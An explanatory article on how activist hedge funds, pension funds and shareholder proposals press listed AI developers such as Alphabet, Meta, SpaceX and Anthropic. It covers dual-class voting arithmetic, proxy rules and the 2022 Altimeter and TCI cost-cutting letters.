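# Activist investors and shareholder proposals at listed AI developers

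## Who can press a listed AI developer, and by what means

Shareholder activism is the use of a stake in a company to press its managers for change. Activist hedge funds are private investment funds that buy a stake in a company and push for changes meant to raise its share price. At listed AI developers, they ask for lower costs and higher returns. Other shareholders, including pension funds, religious orders and campaign groups, ask boards to supervise AI more closely and publish more about its risks. They often do this through shareholder proposals, which are resolutions that a shareholder, not the board, puts to a vote at a company meeting.

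Until 2026 the main American targets were large technology groups for which AI was one business among several: Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Two more companies went public that year. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with his AI company xAI in February and completed its initial public offering (IPO) on 15 June (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced on 20 November that it had closed an IPO of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It was the first frontier lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, to list on its own. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) calls it the first listing of a frontier lab, but xAI had reached the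 market five months earlier as part of SpaceX.

### What a share's vote decides

Shareholders own a company in a loose sense, but state law gives the board of directors the job of running it, and the board delegates daily decisions to executives. *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a Congressional Research Service primer for the US Congress, explains how this separation can hurt shareholders. Executives may expand the company more than is good for shareholders, hold too much cash, overpay themselves or avoid risks that a shareholder with many other holdings would take. Voting is one remedy. Shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers, changes to the corporate charter and executive pay plans.

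The election of directors matters most, because the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. The vote on executive pay, known as say-on-pay, is weaker because the result does not bind the board. US law requires most listed companies to hold a say-on-pay vote at least every three years.

Hardly any shareholders attend company meetings. They vote by proxy instead, which means they authorise somebody else to cast their votes. Early American courts mostly refused to accept proxies unless a charter or statute allowed them, but nearly every state wrote a right to proxy voting into its law between 1870 and 1900, once large companies had owners scattered across the country. Managers then abused the system by sending out forms that gave them sweeping authority, sometimes for several years, and sometimes without telling shareholders everything that would come to a vote. In 1934, Congress let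 federal regulators police the practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) now bars companies from sending out a proxy card, the form on which shareholders mark their votes, without a proxy statement describing what they are voting on.

Alphabet's 2026 meeting, held online on 5 June, illustrates how shareholders vote. Anyone who held voting shares on a set date could vote online, by telephone or by post until the evening before the meeting. The proxy statement from Alphabet (2026) names five people, including chief executive Sundar Pichai, who cast these votes as shareholders instruct and use their own discretion on any other matter properly raised. Broadridge, an outside firm, counts the votes, and Alphabet must publish the final result within four business days.

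Any shareholder who meets the conditions in the company's bylaws and the SEC's rules can nominate directors. In a contested election, the company must use a universal proxy card, which lists both sides' candidates so that voters can choose some from each. Alphabet shareholders must give notice of nominations for the 2027 meeting between 5 February and 7 March of that year. Winning a seat is harder than nominating a candidate, as the arithmetic below shows.

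### Asking the board and binding it

Most shareholder proposals are advisory (lawyers say "precatory"), meaning that shareholders use them to request or recommend an action, not to require it. State law, as the SEC has long read it, gives business decisions to the board, so shareholders generally may not order the board to make a particular one. Even if every shareholder voted for an advisory proposal, the board could lawfully decline to act on it, though the directors would then have to face the same shareholders at the next board election.

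*Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a proposal listed by the investor network PRI, is worded as a request, even though equal votes for all shares would end the chief executive's voting majority. It begins, "Shareholders request that our Board take all practicable steps in its control", and recommends phasing out unequal voting within seven years or another period that the board can justify. It also disclaims any wish to limit the board's judgment unnecessarily. This deferential wording makes the proposal a proper subject for a shareholder vote.

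Shareholders can usually amend the bylaws themselves. These are the company's internal rules on matters such as meetings and nominations. Unlike an advisory proposal, a bylaw amendment binds the company if it passes. But state law limits what bylaws can do, and probably wouldn't allow one that ordered the company to stop training a model. SEC Rule 14a-8, a federal regulation, requires companies to include qualifying proposals of both kinds in their own proxy statements, so the sponsor doesn't have to pay to write to every shareholder.

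### Who the investors are and what they want

An activist hedge fund wants the share price to rise, usually within a few years. It tends to hold a few percent of the company or less, so it needs other shareholders' support. It can approach managers privately, publish a letter arguing that the company wastes money, and, if that fails, nominate its own directors. At an AI developer, the obvious complaint is that capital spending on data centres and chips may not produce returns for years.

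Index funds hold far more shares but do far less in public. An index fund buys the shares in a market index in set proportions, so its manager cannot sell a company's shares in protest at the company's conduct. The manager can still vote the shares and discuss the company's conduct with it in private, which investors call "engagement". In its latest filing on the subject, from February 2024, BlackRock reported holding 6.1 percent of Alphabet's ordinary voting shares. Vanguard had reported a stake that would come to about 8.5 percent, although its units have reported their holdings separately since a reorganisation in January 2026.

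Pension funds and sovereign funds (which invest a state's wealth) owe money to people decades from now. Many of them own a slice of nearly every listed company, so they have a reason to care about harm that one company does to the others or to the whole economy. They also care about their own rights as owners. In June 2026 the Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an American association whose members include large public pension funds, wrote to SpaceX to object that public buyers would get one vote a share while holders of the other class would get ten, and that Musk would control the election of the entire board (CII, 2026). An earlier letter from fund overseers made the similar complaint that Musk could lose his posts only if he voted against himself (Fortune, 2026).

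Faith-based investors and campaign groups typically own few shares, which they use to raise moral or policy questions. Shareholders have made such proposals for decades. Around 1951 a shareholder asked the Greyhound bus company to consider ending racially segregated seating in the South, and SEC staff let the company leave the proposal out of its proxy statement. In 1970 a federal appeals court considered a proposal that Dow Chemical stop making napalm.

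Filers now come from both the political left and right, and their concerns sometimes overlap. Trillium, an investment firm that specialises in sustainable investing, filed a proposal at Alphabet about emissions from data centres. Trillium (2026) pointed out that Alphabet's emissions had risen 51 percent above their 2019 level by 2024, while the company's goal was to halve them by 2030. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Alphabet and Meta to assess the risks of using other people's data improperly to train AI, a concern that privacy campaigners on the left could share. Glass Lewis counted more than 175 shareholder proposals of all kinds that went to a vote at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta combined over five years, in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

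Glass Lewis is itself a participant, as a proxy adviser, a firm that sells voting recommendations and voting services to investors. Its only rival of similar standing is Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). A large fund may have to vote at thousands of meetings a year, many in the same few weeks, and few funds can study every item. The votes belong to the clients, so advisers have influence only because clients follow or at least consult their recommendations.

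Unlike all of these, a short seller profits when the share price falls. It borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before it has to return them. An activist short seller also publishes a critical report, for example on the company's accounting or exaggerated claims about a product. It has no vote, since the right to vote passes to whoever bought the borrowed shares. It doesn't need one, because other investors sell if they believe the report.

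### How a tenth of the shares can outvote the rest

Any method that relies on votes is limited by how the company allocates them. In the simplest arrangement, each share has one vote. A company with dual-class shares issues at least two kinds, and one kind, usually held by the founders, carries more votes per share.

An invented company has 1,000 shares. Its founder owns 100 of them, with ten votes each, and outside shareholders own the other 900, with one vote each.

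- The founder has 100 × 10 = 1,000 votes.
- The outside shareholders have 900 × 1 = 900 votes.
- The founder's part of the total is 1,000 ÷ 1,900, or 52.6 percent.

The founder would bear only a tenth of any loss in the company's value but, with 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, would win every vote that needs a simple majority. If the founder opposes a proposal that 600 of the 900 outside votes support, the official result is 31.6 percent in favor (600 ÷ 1,900). Anyone who reads only that number will think the proposal is unpopular, although two thirds of the outside votes supported it.

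If a fraction *f* of the shares carries *k* votes each and the rest carry one, the shares with extra votes hold a majority when *kf* is greater than 1 − *f*, which means *f* is greater than 1 ÷ (*k* + 1). With ten votes a share, the threshold is one eleventh, or about 9.1 percent. The founder in the example could therefore convert nine of the 100 special shares into ordinary ones, sell them, and still win by 910 votes to 909.

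Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, lists about 2,196 million Class A shares with one vote each and 342 million Class B shares with ten. Class B makes up 13.5 percent of the shares but carries 60.9 percent of the votes, and Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of it. A similar share structure at Alphabet leaves BlackRock with 2.5 percent of the votes, though it holds 6.1 percent of the ordinary voting shares.

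In 2026 shareholders at Meta and Alphabet voted on proposals to give every share one vote. Glass Lewis reports support of 26.5 percent at Meta and 31.2 percent at Alphabet, where founders hold 60.8 and 52.9 percent of the votes respectively. If the founders cast all their votes against, about two thirds of the outside votes at each company were in favour (26.5 ÷ 39.2 and 31.2 ÷ 47.1). The true proportion was probably somewhat higher, because some outside shareholders do not vote. Low total support at a founder-controlled company is therefore poor evidence that outside investors oppose a proposal, though they may.

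Founders defend dual-class shares as a way to protect long-term plans from impatient investors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, such technology companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class fell behind by 2.4 points. This does not establish that founder control caused the better returns, because founders of companies in high demand may find it easier to insist on keeping control.

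### Where insiders hold the vote

Insiders hold a majority of the general vote at four of the six listed developers below. The figures for SpaceX and Anthropic come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Both are preliminary prospectuses, which companies file before selling shares, so final details may differ slightly.

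| Company | Votes per share | Largest insiders' part of the vote | Do insiders control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Class A one, Class B ten, Class C none | Larry Page 27.4%, Sergey Brin 25.3% | Yes, if the two vote together |
| Meta | Class A one, Class B ten | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | Yes |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | Class A one, Class B ten | Elon Musk, about 82.3% | Yes |
| Anthropic | Class A one; a single founders' share has 50.1% of the general vote | Seven co-founders jointly, 50.1% plus their ordinary shares | Yes on general matters, but a separate trust elects most of the board |
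| Amazon | One | No insider near a majority | No |
| Microsoft | One | No insider near a majority | No |

Anthropic fits the table least well. Its founders control general shareholder votes, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can choose most of the directors. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

OpenAI was still a private company in early December 2026. It had filed confidentially for an IPO, which lets the SEC review a draft prospectus before the public sees it (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), but its chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer aiming for a listing that year (dpa-AFX, *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*). *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report of 4 December carried in the Hindustan Times, described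 a possible listing in 2027 and investors' growing worry about the company's finances. Those investors can press OpenAI through private contracts and funding rounds, but they have no public share price or proxy vote to use.

A founder who controls the vote can ignore both a pension fund that wants an independent check on dangerous models and a hedge fund that wants the safety budget cut. Outsiders who cannot win a vote must rely on the founder's need for more capital, pressure from employees paid in shares, embarrassment, or a persuasive argument. Investors who want returns and investors who want oversight do not have equal access to these sources of influence, so one group may be better able to change what a listed AI developer does.

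## How an activist hedge fund runs a campaign

An activist hedge fund looks for shares it thinks are cheap because of something managers are doing or failing to do. *Shareholder Activism Approaching the 2026 Midpoint* (Alsheimer, Ho and Shim, 2026) counted campaigns between January and the start of June 2026, and hedge funds ran about 68 percent of them.

### From the first purchase to a list of directors

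Alsheimer and his co-authors work at a law firm that defends companies against activists, so they know what attracts a fund, though they aren't neutral. Funds are drawn to companies that own several businesses with little in common, where the market values the whole at less than the parts might fetch separately. Heavy spending that managers haven't clearly linked to future profits also attracts them, as does discontent among existing shareholders. Saffari reports in *2026 Proxy Season Review* that about 12 percent of the companies that lost a say-on-pay vote in 2025 had drawn an activist so far in 2026, compared with a usual rate of about 5 percent. Poor results may explain both the lost vote and the activist's arrival.

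The fund buys quietly at first, because the price tends to climb once other investors learn that an activist is involved. Under US law, anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's voting shares must file a Schedule 13D with the SEC within five business days. The fund must disclose who controls it, how it paid for the shares and any plans it has for the company, such as replacing directors or seeking a sale. Funds that agree to act together count as a single holder. Passive investors can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G, if they limit what they ask of managers.

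A fund that owns less than 5 percent of a company's shares doesn't have to file a Schedule 13D. Other investors may first learn of its stake from the quarterly list of holdings that large investment managers publish, or from the fund's own announcement.

Most funds then talk privately with the chief executive or the board, which lets the company make concessions without a public defeat. If the talks fail, the fund publishes a letter meant as much for other shareholders as for the board. Saffari finds that funds increasingly start well before the deadline for nominating directors. This gives them more time to win over other investors and makes resistance more expensive for the company.

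A fund's main threat is to nominate directors, and it can make that threat privately. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes how Garden Investments privately nominated a list of directors at Fortune Brands, the home products maker, and demanded a new plan for choosing the chief executive. The company soon backed away from the candidate it had announced and put a Garden employee on its board.

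Nominating directors takes a lot of time and money, so some funds look for cheaper options. In a "withhold" campaign, the fund asks shareholders to vote against the company's directors without proposing replacements. Other funds nominate directors, then withdraw the nominations once the company makes a concession. Booth (2025), in *Counting the cost of a proxy fight*, gives the example of Engine Capital, which dropped its board campaign at the ride-hailing company Lyft in 2025 after Lyft expanded its share buyback programme.

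### The universal proxy card and the turn to settlements

If neither side gives way, shareholders choose between the candidates at the annual meeting. Before September 2022, each side sent out a proxy card that normally listed only its own candidates. A shareholder who wanted six of the company's candidates and two of the fund's generally had to attend the meeting to vote for them. Since then, a universal proxy card has listed all the candidates together. If the company nominates eight people for an eight-seat board and the fund nominates three, shareholders see eleven names and can vote for up to eight. The eight candidates with the most votes win.

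The fund can try to replace only one or two weak directors. But SEC rules require it to solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power, so it can't rely on the company alone to circulate its candidates' names.

Saffari argues that the universal proxy card has made it almost impossible to win a majority of the board but easier to win a single seat. Barclays (2025) counted ten US proxy fights that went to a vote in 2024. Activists won seats at three of the companies, taking six of the 38 seats they sought. Barclays concluded that the card had not radically changed these contests, though it had made the choice of candidates more important.

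The universal proxy card has also made votes harder to predict, and both sides may prefer a certain seat to an uncertain vote. In a typical settlement, the fund gets one or more board seats, drops its campaign and promises not to start another for a set period. Settlements were already common before 2022, so the card can explain only part of their dominance. In the first half of 2026, activists won 85 US board seats, 84 of them by settlement, according to Stoyanov (2026), in *M&A and AI Shape Shareholder Activism in 2026*. Only 12 US companies faced a proxy contest in that half-year, a third fewer than a year earlier.

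Counts of activist campaigns vary widely by source. Rossman, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism*, recorded 255 campaigns worldwide in 2025 at companies worth more than $500 million, the most in any year. The United States accounted for 55 percent of them. Skadden's *As Activism Becomes a Year-Round Sport* cites a wider count by the data company FactSet, which found 313 campaigns against US companies that year. Barclays (2026) counted 68 US campaigns in the first half of 2026.

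Legal 500's *Shareholder Activism In The Energy Sector* (2026), drawing on Barclays data, reports 179 campaigns worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, 7 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025. Activists won 67 board seats through 32 settlements at US companies in those nine months. Larger US companies signed a record 52 settlements in all of 2025, according to Legal 500's *Shareholder Activism In The Utility Sector* (2026).

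### What the fund gains and what everyone else gets free

A campaign raises the price of every share, including those of holders who did nothing. Suppose a fund owns a fraction *s* of a company worth *V*, its campaign lifts the price by a proportion *r*, and the campaign costs *C*. Then:

- The fund gains *sVr* − *C*.
- The other shareholders gain (1 − *s*)*Vr* and pay nothing.

Gantchev (2013), in *The costs of shareholder activism*, estimated *C* from campaigns between 2000 and 2007. He estimated the cost of each stage of a campaign: negotiating over demands, seeking board representation, and fighting a proxy contest. A campaign that reached a proxy contest cost $10.71 million on average. The table applies that number to two invented companies where every share has one vote. In both, the fund invests $1 billion and the campaign raises the share price by 5 percent.

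| | $20 billion company | $2 trillion company |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's stake | 5% | 0.05% |
| Rise in the company's value | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Fund's part of the rise | $50 million | $50 million |
| Fund's gain after costs | $39.29 million | $39.29 million |
| Other shareholders' gain | $950 million | $99.95 billion |
| Further votes needed for a majority of all shares | just over 45% | just over 49.95% |

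The fund makes the same profit either way, since that depends on how much it invested and how far the price moved, but it has less influence at the larger company. A 5 percent holder is often among a company's largest shareholders, and managers will usually take its call. At the $2 trillion company, the same stake would cost $100 billion, which no activist fund is likely to put into a single investment. A fund there has to settle for a fraction of a percent and persuade the index funds, pension funds and other holders who own nearly all the other shares.

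To raise the value of a $2 trillion company by 5 percent, an activist fund has to find a change worth $100 billion. Selling one neglected division might produce a 5 percent rise at a much smaller company, but few single decisions would add $100 billion to the larger one.

Gantchev's estimate is old, and costs vary widely. Booth reports that activists budgeted about $1.8 million on average for proxy fights in 2025, while companies expected to spend $4.6 million. But Elliott Investment Management, one of the busiest activist funds, spent roughly $33 million that year on its campaign at the oil refiner Phillips 66, where it won two of the four board seats it wanted. If the campaign in the table cost $33 million, the fund's gain would fall to $17 million at either company.

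Because the fund pays the full cost of a campaign but gets only a small part of the benefit, it will pass over some changes that would be good for shareholders as a group. At the $20 billion company, a campaign that added $150 million in value would be worth 14 times its cost, but the fund's 5 percent share would be only $7.5 million, so it would lose about $3.2 million. Gantchev found that costs took more than two thirds of activists' returns and left the average fund with a net return close to zero. The top quarter of activists did better on their campaigns than on their passive investments, which may help to explain why a few large funds run so many of the campaigns.

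### Technology campaigns since 2023

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, had several activist funds among its shareholders in early 2023, including Elliott, Starboard and ValueAct. The company had already announced plans to cut about a tenth of its staff. In January it gave ValueAct's chief executive a board seat, and in March it raised its profit target and expanded its share buyback to $20 billion. Elliott then withdrew its board nominees. The funds got much of what they wanted without a vote, though Salesforce might have cut costs anyway after hiring so many people during the pandemic.

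Texas Instruments, which makes chips for cars and industrial equipment, offers a closer precedent for a dispute over AI spending. In May 2024 Elliott revealed a $2.5 billion stake, less than 2 percent of the company, and argued in a public letter that Texas Instruments was building factories too far ahead of demand. Three months later the company published a range for its 2026 capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as factories), with the amount depending on demand. Elliott's small stake and public letter were apparently enough to get this more flexible plan.

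One campaign at an AI supplier reached a shareholder vote, though over a takeover rather than board seats. In 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, agreed to buy the data-centre operator Core Scientific. The hedge fund Two Seas Capital argued that the price was too low, and Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down that October.

No activist hedge fund appears to have taken a board contest to a vote at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft between 2023 and 2026. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic in November 2026, which left little time for a contest at either. Saffari found that six of the 98 campaigns that concluded in 2026 went to a vote. The five she names were at much smaller companies, including the lingerie retailer Victoria's Secret and the shipowner Genco.

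Technology was the most frequent target in the count by Alsheimer and colleagues, with about 21 percent of campaigns. In Lazard's *Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026), 46 percent of technology campaigns in the first half of the year included demands about strategy, many of them about the company's approach to AI. An activist may well want a company to adopt AI faster. Stoyanov describes campaigns in which investors pressed companies to use AI to cut costs, which would bring AI developers more business.

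Pershing Square, the firm of activist investor Bill Ackman, defended spending by Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet in a letter to shareholders on 2 November 2026. It expected their combined capital expenditure to reach about $740 billion that year, up from $140 billion in 2023. Asianet Newsable's *Bill Ackman's Pershing Square Says Wall Street Is 'Penalizing Hyperscalers'* (2026) quotes the firm's view that this spending is "offensive rather than defensive", meaning that it is intended to produce growth and not just protect existing business. The companies' shares had risen 8 percent on average in 2026 while their earnings grew about 27 percent, a gap that Pershing Square attributed to investors' doubts about whether the spending would pay off.

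Pershing Square bases part of its answer on figures from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, which Globes' *ביל אקמן במכתב אופטימי לעתיד ה־AI* (2026) reports in Hebrew. Jassy says servers earn back their cost in just under three years and last at least five or six, while the buildings around them last 30 years or more. If these figures are right, a fund that forced Amazon to cut back would make it give up profitable investments. But the figures come from a company defending its own budget, and Pershing Square has invested in Amazon and Meta, so it gains if other investors are persuaded.

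### What a founder's majority blocks

A fund could threaten a board contest at Microsoft or Amazon, where no insider has close to a majority of the votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's 61 percent of the votes would defeat the fund's candidates even if every other shareholder backed them. Companies settle largely to avoid a vote they might lose, so the fund would also have less leverage in negotiations with Meta before the meeting.

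Activists can sometimes win a board seat even at a company with a controlling shareholder, because some of these companies let holders of ordinary shares elect part of the board separately. Ingles Markets, a supermarket chain, is one example, and Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) records that two investment firms won a seat there in April. Meta and Alphabet have no such arrangement, so their founders' extra votes count towards every seat. At Avalon Holdings, also in the scorecard, a holder of 36 percent of one share class has feuded with the controlling shareholder for two decades without removing him from control.

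Even when a founder controls the vote, a fund can publish its case, and other investors may sell their shares if they find it convincing. A falling share price reduces the founder's wealth and makes it more expensive to pay employees in shares. Altimeter at Meta and TCI at Alphabet could apply only this kind of pressure when they published letters in 2022 asking the companies to cut costs.

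## The 2022 letters to Meta and Alphabet

On 24 October 2022 Altimeter Capital, a Californian technology investor, published an open letter asking Meta to employ fewer people and spend less. TCI Fund Management, a London hedge fund, wrote a similar letter to Alphabet on 15 November and a second on 20 January 2023. By then both companies had announced the largest layoffs in their history. But founders controlled the vote at both, and much of the cost-cutting had begun before the funds sent their letters.

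### What Altimeter asked of Meta

Botros (2022), in *Less metaverse and more layoffs*, reports that Altimeter owned 2.5 million Meta shares, which was about 0.1 percent of the company. Brad Gerstner, Altimeter's chief executive, made three requests:

- Cut staff costs by at least 20 percent.
- Cut capital expenditure by at least $5 billion, from about $30 billion a year to $25 billion.
- Spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse, the immersive virtual world after which Zuckerberg had renamed the company.

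Gerstner thought these changes would double Meta's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) to $40 billion a year. He pointed out that Meta had grown from 25,000 to 85,000 employees in four years, according to Tech.co's *Meta Investor Slams Zuckerberg, Pushes to Reduce Staff Costs by 20%*. Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending* reports that he wanted the cut in staff costs made by 1 January 2023. This would only have returned them to their mid-2021 level, when, he argued, Meta had enough people to run much the same business.

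Gerstner was harshest about the metaverse. Meta had said results might take 10 to 15 years, and he called a total investment of more than $100 billion in an unknown future "super-sized and terrifying". He wrote that confusion about the project wouldn't matter much if it cost $1 billion or $2 billion a year, because investors could then focus on the core business and "the breakthroughs in AI" (quoted in Payment Expert's *Time to get fit*, 2022).

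Meta's shares had already fallen more than 60 percent that year. Gerstner wrote that they had fallen 55 percent over 18 months, compared with an average of 19 percent at other large technology companies, and concluded that investors had lost confidence in Meta in particular. He ended politely, writing that "we don't have any demands."

### What Meta did, and when

Meta had been cutting costs for months. In May 2022 it stopped or slowed hiring for most middle and senior jobs. In June it cut its plans for hiring engineers by at least 30 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *Altimeter wants Meta to cut spending and jobs*. A wider hiring freeze followed in late September. SiliconANGLE's *In letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta investor takes issue with the metaverse* (2022) mentions reports from the same month that Meta wanted to cut its staff by 10 percent. Botros noted that when Gerstner's letter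 appeared, Meta was reportedly considering layoffs that could affect 15 percent of its staff.

On 26 October, in its first official news after the letter, Meta (2022) reported that quarterly revenue had fallen 4 percent from a year earlier while costs had risen 19 percent. Free cash flow had dropped from $9.5 billion to $173 million. Against Gerstner's wishes, Meta still planned to keep its headcount roughly flat through 2023, raise capital expenditure, and let losses grow significantly at Reality Labs, its metaverse division. The shares lost about a quarter of their value the next day.

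On 9 November Zuckerberg announced that Meta would lay off more than 11,000 people, about 13 percent of its staff. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees* (2022), he took the blame for assuming that the pandemic's surge in online commerce would last. He also cited the weak economy, stronger competition and the loss of data used to target advertisements. He didn't mention Altimeter, but he promised a leaner cost structure than the one the company had "outlined to investors recently", two weeks earlier.

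Meta lowered its forecast ranges for 2023 that day in November (SiliconANGLE, 2022) and again in February with its annual results (Meta, 2023).

| Date of forecast | Total expenses expected in 2023 | Capital expenditure expected in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2022 | $96–101 billion | $34–39 billion |
| 9 November 2022 | $94–100 billion | $34–37 billion |
| 1 February 2023 | $89–95 billion | $30–33 billion |

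The midpoint of Meta's capital expenditure range fell from $36.5 billion to $31.5 billion in just over three months. Gerstner had suggested a cut of the same size, but from $30 billion to $25 billion, so Meta was still planning to spend far more than he had proposed. The company attributed the February reduction to a cheaper data-centre design that could handle both AI and other computing. It cancelled several projects and wrote off $1.34 billion of data-centre assets.

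Also in February, Zuckerberg named 2023 the "Year of Efficiency" and Meta added $40 billion to its share buyback programme. The shares rose 23 percent the next day. In March he announced about 10,000 more layoffs. At the end of 2023 Meta employed roughly 67,000 people, 23 percent fewer than in September 2022. Gerstner had asked for a cut in staff costs rather than headcount, and had wanted it a year sooner, but the reduction was at least as large as he had sought.

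Meta's free cash flow also passed Gerstner's target, rising from $18.4 billion in 2022 to about $43 billion in 2023. Lower costs and a strong recovery in advertising revenue both contributed. Meta did not accept the request he had argued hardest for, a $5 billion cap on investment in Reality Labs. The division lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and about $16 billion in 2023. Operating losses and investment budgets are different measures, but losses that large are incompatible with the cap.

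### What TCI asked of Alphabet

TCI was a much larger investor. According to BNN Bloomberg, its founder, Christopher Hohn, wrote that TCI had held Alphabet shares since 2017 and owned more than $6 billion of them. That was only about half a percent of the company.

Hohn's main complaint was that costs were growing faster than sales. According to PYMNTS, expenses in the latest quarter had risen 18 percent from a year earlier, while revenue had risen 6 percent. Staff numbers had grown by about 20 percent a year since 2017. Former Alphabet executives had told TCI that the business could run better with significantly fewer people, Data Center Dynamics reported. Hohn also cited unnamed industry experts as support. The words he quoted from them, as given in Techzine's *Activist investor calls on Alphabet to reduce headcount and costs*, match a sentence of opinion in the letter to Meta that Gerstner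 had published three weeks earlier.

Hohn also calculated that the median Alphabet employee earned 67 percent more than the median Microsoft employee, and saw "no justification for this enormous disparity". He wanted Alphabet to publish a profit margin target and tie executives' pay to it. SiliconANGLE's *Activist investor TCI urges Alphabet to reduce costs* (2022) reports that the target applied to Google Services, the division that includes search. Google Services had an operating margin of 39 percent in 2021, so Hohn thought at least 40 percent was easily achievable.

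He then turned to Other Bets, the group of experimental businesses that includes the self-driving car company Waymo. TCI estimated that Other Bets had lost $20 billion in five years on revenue of $3 billion and was losing $6 billion a year. Hohn wanted Alphabet to cut that annual loss by at least half, with dramatic reductions at Waymo. (Techzine attributes the $20 billion loss to Waymo alone, but SiliconANGLE attributes it to the whole group, which fits better with the revenue figure.) He also asked Alphabet to return more of its $116 billion in cash to shareholders by buying back shares faster than its rate at the time of $60 billion a year.

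Alphabet's shares rose by as much as 4.6 percent after TCI posted the letter. TCI would have gained about $276 million on its holding, without paying for a proxy contest, if the letter had caused the whole rise and the rise had lasted. That figure is an upper limit because other news also moves share prices.

### What Alphabet did

Like Meta, Alphabet had started to slow down before an activist publicly addressed it. In September 2022, Pichai said he hoped to make the company 20 percent more efficient. In late October, according to The Irish Times' *Investor TCI urges Alphabet to cut excessive head count and costs* (2022), Alphabet said it would cut hiring by more than half.

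On 20 January 2023 Pichai told employees that Alphabet would cut about 12,000 jobs, more than 6 percent of its workforce. Love, Alba and Bergen (2023) noted that investors had been pressing the company to curb its spending more aggressively. Hohn wrote again the same day, calling the decision "a step in the right direction" but asking Alphabet to shrink to around 150,000 people, its size at the end of 2021. Business Insider put that reduction at around 20 percent. Hohn also urged Pichai to limit pay in shares while the price was low, and thanked him for their recent dialogue about costs, so the two sides had evidently talked privately between the letters.

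Alphabet's accounts for the following two years show how little of the rest it adopted.

| TCI's request | What followed at Alphabet |
|---|---|
| Reduce staff to about 150,000 | About 182,500 employees at the end of 2023, down from 190,000 a year earlier |
| Reduce pay, especially in shares | Share-based pay rose from about $19 billion in 2022 to $22 billion in 2023 |
| Publish a margin target of at least 40% for Google Services | No public target; the margin was about 35% in 2023 and just under 40% in 2024 |
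| Halve the annual loss at Other Bets | Losses of about $4.1 billion in 2023 and $4.4 billion in 2024 |
| Buy back more shares | About $59 billion in 2022 and $62 billion in each of the next two years |

Two of these results look better for TCI than they should. Alphabet moved DeepMind, its AI research company, out of Other Bets at the start of 2023. Without DeepMind, Other Bets had lost about $4.6 billion in 2022, so the real improvement was modest. The margin also benefited from an accounting change in January 2023, when Alphabet began spreading the cost of its servers over six years instead of four. In July 2024, Alphabet promised Waymo up to $5 billion more.

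### Did the letters cause the cuts?

The argument that the letters led to the layoffs rests mainly on timing. Meta announced layoffs 16 days after Altimeter's letter, and Alphabet did so nine weeks after TCI's. Meta also changed its plans quickly. On 26 October it expected to keep its headcount flat, and two weeks later it was cutting an eighth of its staff.

The timing is weaker evidence of Altimeter's influence than it first appears. Meta's managers had presumably read the letter by 26 October, when they published a budget that disregarded it. The share price then fell by about a quarter in one day, before the layoffs, so Zuckerberg was probably responding more to shareholders in general than to Altimeter. Gerstner may still have influenced how those shareholders reacted, since his letter, published two days before the budget, had given them three simple numbers to compare with Meta's plans.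 Outsiders cannot measure that influence.

Meta also had other reasons to cut. Its quarterly profit had halved, and Fortune (2022) reported before Meta announced the layoffs that Zuckerberg had been warning for months that the company would have to reduce its expenses and headcount. DW's *Meta cuts 11,000 jobs, Mark Zuckerberg apologizes to staff* (2022) reported the layoffs alongside similar moves at Twitter and Microsoft.

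Microsoft is a useful comparison because no activist had published a comparable letter to it. On 18 January 2023, two days before Alphabet announced its cuts, Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts, a little under 5 percent of its staff. Alphabet cut just over 6 percent. If Alphabet would otherwise have cut about the same share as Microsoft, TCI's letter can account for perhaps one or two percentage points of Alphabet's cut. Meta's first round was far deeper, but Meta had also increased its staff by 28 percent in the year to September 2022. These are rough guesses because there are so few companies to compare.

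A better test of the funds' influence is how they fared with requests that the companies' leaders weren't already moving towards. Zuckerberg believed in the metaverse and let its losses grow. Alphabet's leaders believed in Waymo and kept funding it. Alphabet also published no margin target and barely increased its buybacks, even though it had plenty of cash. The funds did best where managers had already decided that the company had hired too many people, which is roughly what one would expect when founders control the vote.

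The letters probably hastened or enlarged cuts that were already coming. Pichai gave Hohn a private hearing, which small shareholders rarely get. Public criticism from a respected investor may also make layoffs easier for a chief executive to justify to the board, or harder to limit to a token number. Showing that the letters started the cuts would take much better evidence, such as board minutes.

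### Research and responsible-AI teams

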